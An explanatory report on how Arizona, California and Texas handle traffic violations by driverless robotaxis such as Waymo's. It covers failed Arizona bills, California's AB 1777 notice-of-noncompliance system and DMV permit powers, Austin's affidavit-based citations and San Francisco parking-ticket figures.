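Two state senators have since proposed changes that would have affected tickets. Senator Bravo's *SB 1466* (Arizona Legislature, 2025) would have banned autonomous vehicles from carrying paying passengers and required a human safety operator in those that carry goods. This would have ended Waymo's business in Arizona and removed most of the problem of whom to cite. The bill kept the rule that the engaged ADS counts as the driver, but its renumbering implies that it deleted the written statement, including the acknowledgement about citations. If so, police would have lost the clause that identifies who receives a citation. The bill got no further than a second reading in the Senate on 5 February 2025, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service, lists it as dead from 27 June.

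Senator Bolick's bill, the Arizona Legislature's *SB 1417* (2026), would have addressed the weakness in section 28-9702 by treating the registered manufacturer or operator as the driver when the ADS is engaged. Waymo could then no longer have argued that the ADS committed the offence and that the company had only filed a form.

The bill would also have introduced civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. These penalties applied to breaches of the rules specific to autonomous vehicles, so the fine for running a red light would probably still have been a few hundred dollars. Companies would have had to report their mileage, collisions and near misses every quarter, but not their traffic tickets, so there would still have been no count of those tickets. One clause would have let cities regulate construction detours that affect autonomous vehicles, which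 the 2021 act does not allow.

BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on SB 1417 after its second reading in the Senate on 28 January 2026, and there is no sign that it became law. In June, KJZZ asked Phil Ting, the former legislator behind California's new law, whether anyone from Arizona had been in touch, and he said nobody had (*California will be able to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations*, 2026). Ting also recalled that California first planned to ticket driverless cars in the ordinary way, but found that the courts did not know how to handle such tickets.

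## How California and Texas handle violations by driverless cars

California did have the legal gap that some accounts of the Phoenix stop attributed to Arizona. In 2023, San Francisco police chief Bill Scott told officers in an internal memo that "no citation for a moving violation can be issued" to a car in driverless mode, according to NBC Bay Area's *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws*. Officers could still write parking tickets.

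California's law on autonomous vehicles, as reprinted in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), defines the operator of an empty car as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". That might have meant Waymo, but the definition applies only to one division of the Vehicle Code, and San Francisco police did not rely on it. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, still called it an open question whether the city's police could write such a citation, and to whom.

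In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when they saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light, Hussain reported in *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, a Los Angeles Times article. They stopped the car, found nobody in the driver's seat, and told Waymo about the "glitch". "Our citation books don't have a box for robot," the department wrote on Facebook, according to Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025). Waymo said it was looking into the incident. As in Phoenix 15 months earlier, police issued no ticket, but the San Bruno officers were following the usual reading of California law.

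### Why California replaced the ticket with a notice

California had already passed a law on violations by driverless cars, Assembly Bill 1777, but police could not use it until July 2026. Phil Ting, then a member of the State Assembly, wrote the bill, and the governor signed it in September 2024.

The bill originally called for ordinary tickets. Under the April 2024 version, police would have cited the manufacturer whenever the automated driving system was driving, even with a person in the driver's seat. After a conviction, the company would have had 60 days to fix the technical error behind the violation. The committee's analysts pointed out that it was unclear how licence points could apply to a driverless car or what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

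Ting told KJZZ that the courts were unprepared for ordinary citations, so he gave the task to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which already issued the companies' permits and could withdraw them. He said the companies worked with him because they knew the alternative could have been a ban or different rules in every city.

The final law created the notice of AV noncompliance and dropped the conviction and the 60-day deadline. Hussain wrote that late amendments had "watered down" the bill. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that wants human operators in driverless trucks, said ordinary Californians would also like to get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket".

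### From the officer's form to the DMV

The law left the details to the DMV, which adopted its rules on 28 April 2026. A notice goes to the manufacturer. California's definition includes a company that installs an ADS in a car somebody else built, so Waymo is responsible for its Jaguars. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out most of the procedure:

1. An officer who sees a violation fills in a form with the offence, date, time, place and number plate, and confirms that the ADS was engaged.
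2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept, and may also give it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
3. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has requested priority review because the driving appeared dangerous.
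4. The DMV can demand more information, including video and audio of the stop, the car's steering and braking commands, and camera footage showing what the software was tracking.
5. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to correct, if anything, according to the Miami Herald.

The officer can also tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Nobody has to sign anything or show a driving licence, and no court is involved. The fourth step lets the DMV obtain the kind of evidence Waymo did not release after the Phoenix stop.

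The rules do not require an officer to send the DMV a copy of the notice after a traffic stop, so the department depends on the company to report its own violation. Ting told KJZZ that the DMV would get the information "instantly", but the company has up to three days to report. A company that withheld a notice would risk its permit, but the DMV would first have to learn of the notice from someone else.

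There is no known public count of the notices police have issued since 1 July 2026, and no notice has a known outcome. The rule on notices does not require the DMV to publish them. In November, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described a video of a Waymo speeding past traffic on a San Francisco freeway and apparently trying to overtake highway patrol cars. The patrol had not commented, and Maxwell did not report whether Waymo had received a notice.

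### No fine, but a permit at risk

A notice carries no fine, court date or points under either Assembly Bill 1777 or the California DMV's rule on notices, but news reports often call it a ticket, as in LAist's *Driverless cars can start getting traffic tickets this summer in California*. The DMV's own announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), encouraged this by saying that police could "cite AV companies for moving violations".

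California does use fines for a different problem, driverless cars that block first responders. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported a new rule in October that penalises companies whose cars are in the way for more than 30 minutes.

A moving violation mainly puts the company's permit at risk. The committee's analysts had described the DMV's earlier power as "all-or-nothing" because the department could only take a permit away. It did this to Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in October 2023, after another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and a Cruise robotaxi then ran her over and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of the video it showed investigators, but Cruise denied this.

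Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also limit the number of cars, their hours, the area they serve or the types of road they use, or require a person on board. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. In that case, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts it once satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

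No set number of notices triggers DMV action. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute the violation. The DMV would generally have to find an unreasonable risk of harm before acting against a permit over bad driving. Notices could help it establish a pattern, but it can make that finding without them.

The department used this power in November 2026 to ban Waymo from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo linked the order to incidents on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order covered only freeways, so Waymo could continue to serve city streets.

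### A human voice within 30 seconds

Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has also required every driverless robotaxi in California to have a two-way voice device that connects police and firefighters to a remote human operator within 30 seconds. The company must also answer a dedicated emergency telephone line for them within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road.

Under California's law, the operator must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as an officer directs, or let the officer move it. Waymo already offered a voice link in Phoenix in 2024, but the law requires these abilities and sets a time limit for answering. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass that instruction to its fleet.

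The DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets the communication requirements. The committee's analysts had noted that permits for commercial service do not expire, so this sanction would affect only companies that wanted to expand. The 2026 rules reduce this problem by allowing the DMV to suspend a permit for breaches of its deployment rules. The analysts also warned that federal law might override some of the bill's equipment requirements.

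### Texas and the six citations in Austin

Since 2017, the Texas Transportation Code has treated the owner of a driverless car as the operator, who can be cited "regardless of whether the person is physically present in the vehicle", as NBC Bay Area quoted it. This is more direct than Arizona's law, which relies on an acknowledgement in a company's filing.

Police in Austin cannot easily ticket a driverless car, even though the rule on liability is clear. For each moving-violation citation, they have to complete a sworn affidavit describing the violation and submit it to the municipal court. Axios had reported six such citations by June 2026. Lieutenant William White, who serves on the city's autonomous vehicle task force, told council members in April that ticketing a human driver takes only a few minutes. He called the procedure for driverless cars "more time-consuming and cumbersome".

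The court then has to work out who should answer for the company and summon that person. Stacy McKenzie of the Austin Municipal Court told Axios that the court also has to manage appearances through lawyers and has limited ways to make a company comply with its orders.

Because each citation takes so much work, the total of six is a poor measure of how often the cars break the law. Axios did not report how any of the cases ended.

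Texas has since adopted rules that require companies to get authorisation from its Department of Motor Vehicles before they run cars without a human driver. The rules do not address citations, according to Axios, so they do not replace the affidavit or require police to report violations to the department.

### Parking tickets

Parking tickets avoid most of these difficulties because they are issued to the vehicle. Brad Cesak, an Austin transport spokesperson, told Axios that ticketing an automated vehicle is "more straightforward" for parking than for a moving violation. But Austin handles some parking violations, such as parking in a space reserved for wheelchair users, through the court.

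Reports differ on how many tickets driverless cars have received in Austin. City records obtained by Axios show 21 parking citations from November 2024 to May 2026, 20 of them to Waymo. But a July 2026 Carscoops headline, *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, puts Waymo's total at 83. The two counts may cover different periods or types of ticket.

San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008, according to city data obtained by the news site Gazetteer SF and summarised by Herger (2026) in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. All were for parking, despite the word "Traffic" in the title. The number rose from 589 in all of 2024, or about 11 a week, to about 80 a week in 2025 and about 146 a week in the first half of 2026. Part of the increase must come from the growth of Waymo's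 service.

The most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, which drew 2,038 tickets. Two addresses two blocks apart near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 946 tickets, more than one in nine of all tickets. Herger argues that the city is partly to blame, because the cars are usually picking up or dropping off riders and there is very little legal kerb space nearby.

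### Whether fines change what a company does

One argument for fines is fairness. A motorist who makes an illegal U-turn has to pay, and Finn complains that a robotaxi company does not. Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli told Axios, "Waymo pays valid tickets issued for our vehicles, like any other driver." According to Maxwell, Bonelli told Gazetteer SF that the company pays its San Francisco tickets through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its cars' parking.

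The San Francisco figures suggest that small fines do little by themselves. The fines cost Waymo about $12,000 a week, or roughly $10 for each of the more than 1,200 cars it now has in the Bay Area, and hundreds of tickets at the same two addresses did not keep the cars away. However, illegal parking is unusually hard to deter with fines, because stopping at the right door saves riders time and helps the business. Driving on the wrong side of the road has no such benefit and could cause a crash, so Waymo has strong reasons to prevent it even without a fine.

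Ting argues that the aim should be to correct the software. A company can update its whole fleet at once, whereas a taxi firm would have to retrain its drivers one by one. He expects the DMV to track whether companies make corrections and to revoke the permits of those that do not. But the law he wrote sets no deadline for a correction, and an update may not be enough. The freeway ban came five months after Waymo updated its software for construction zones.

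Even so, the ban is the best evidence that permit conditions can change a company's behaviour. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving in all five US areas that had it, not only in California. No traffic ticket is known to have had a comparable effect. But a regulator is unlikely to restrict a whole fleet over one illegal U-turn, so a fine could still be useful in such cases, especially if it increased with each repeat of the same error.
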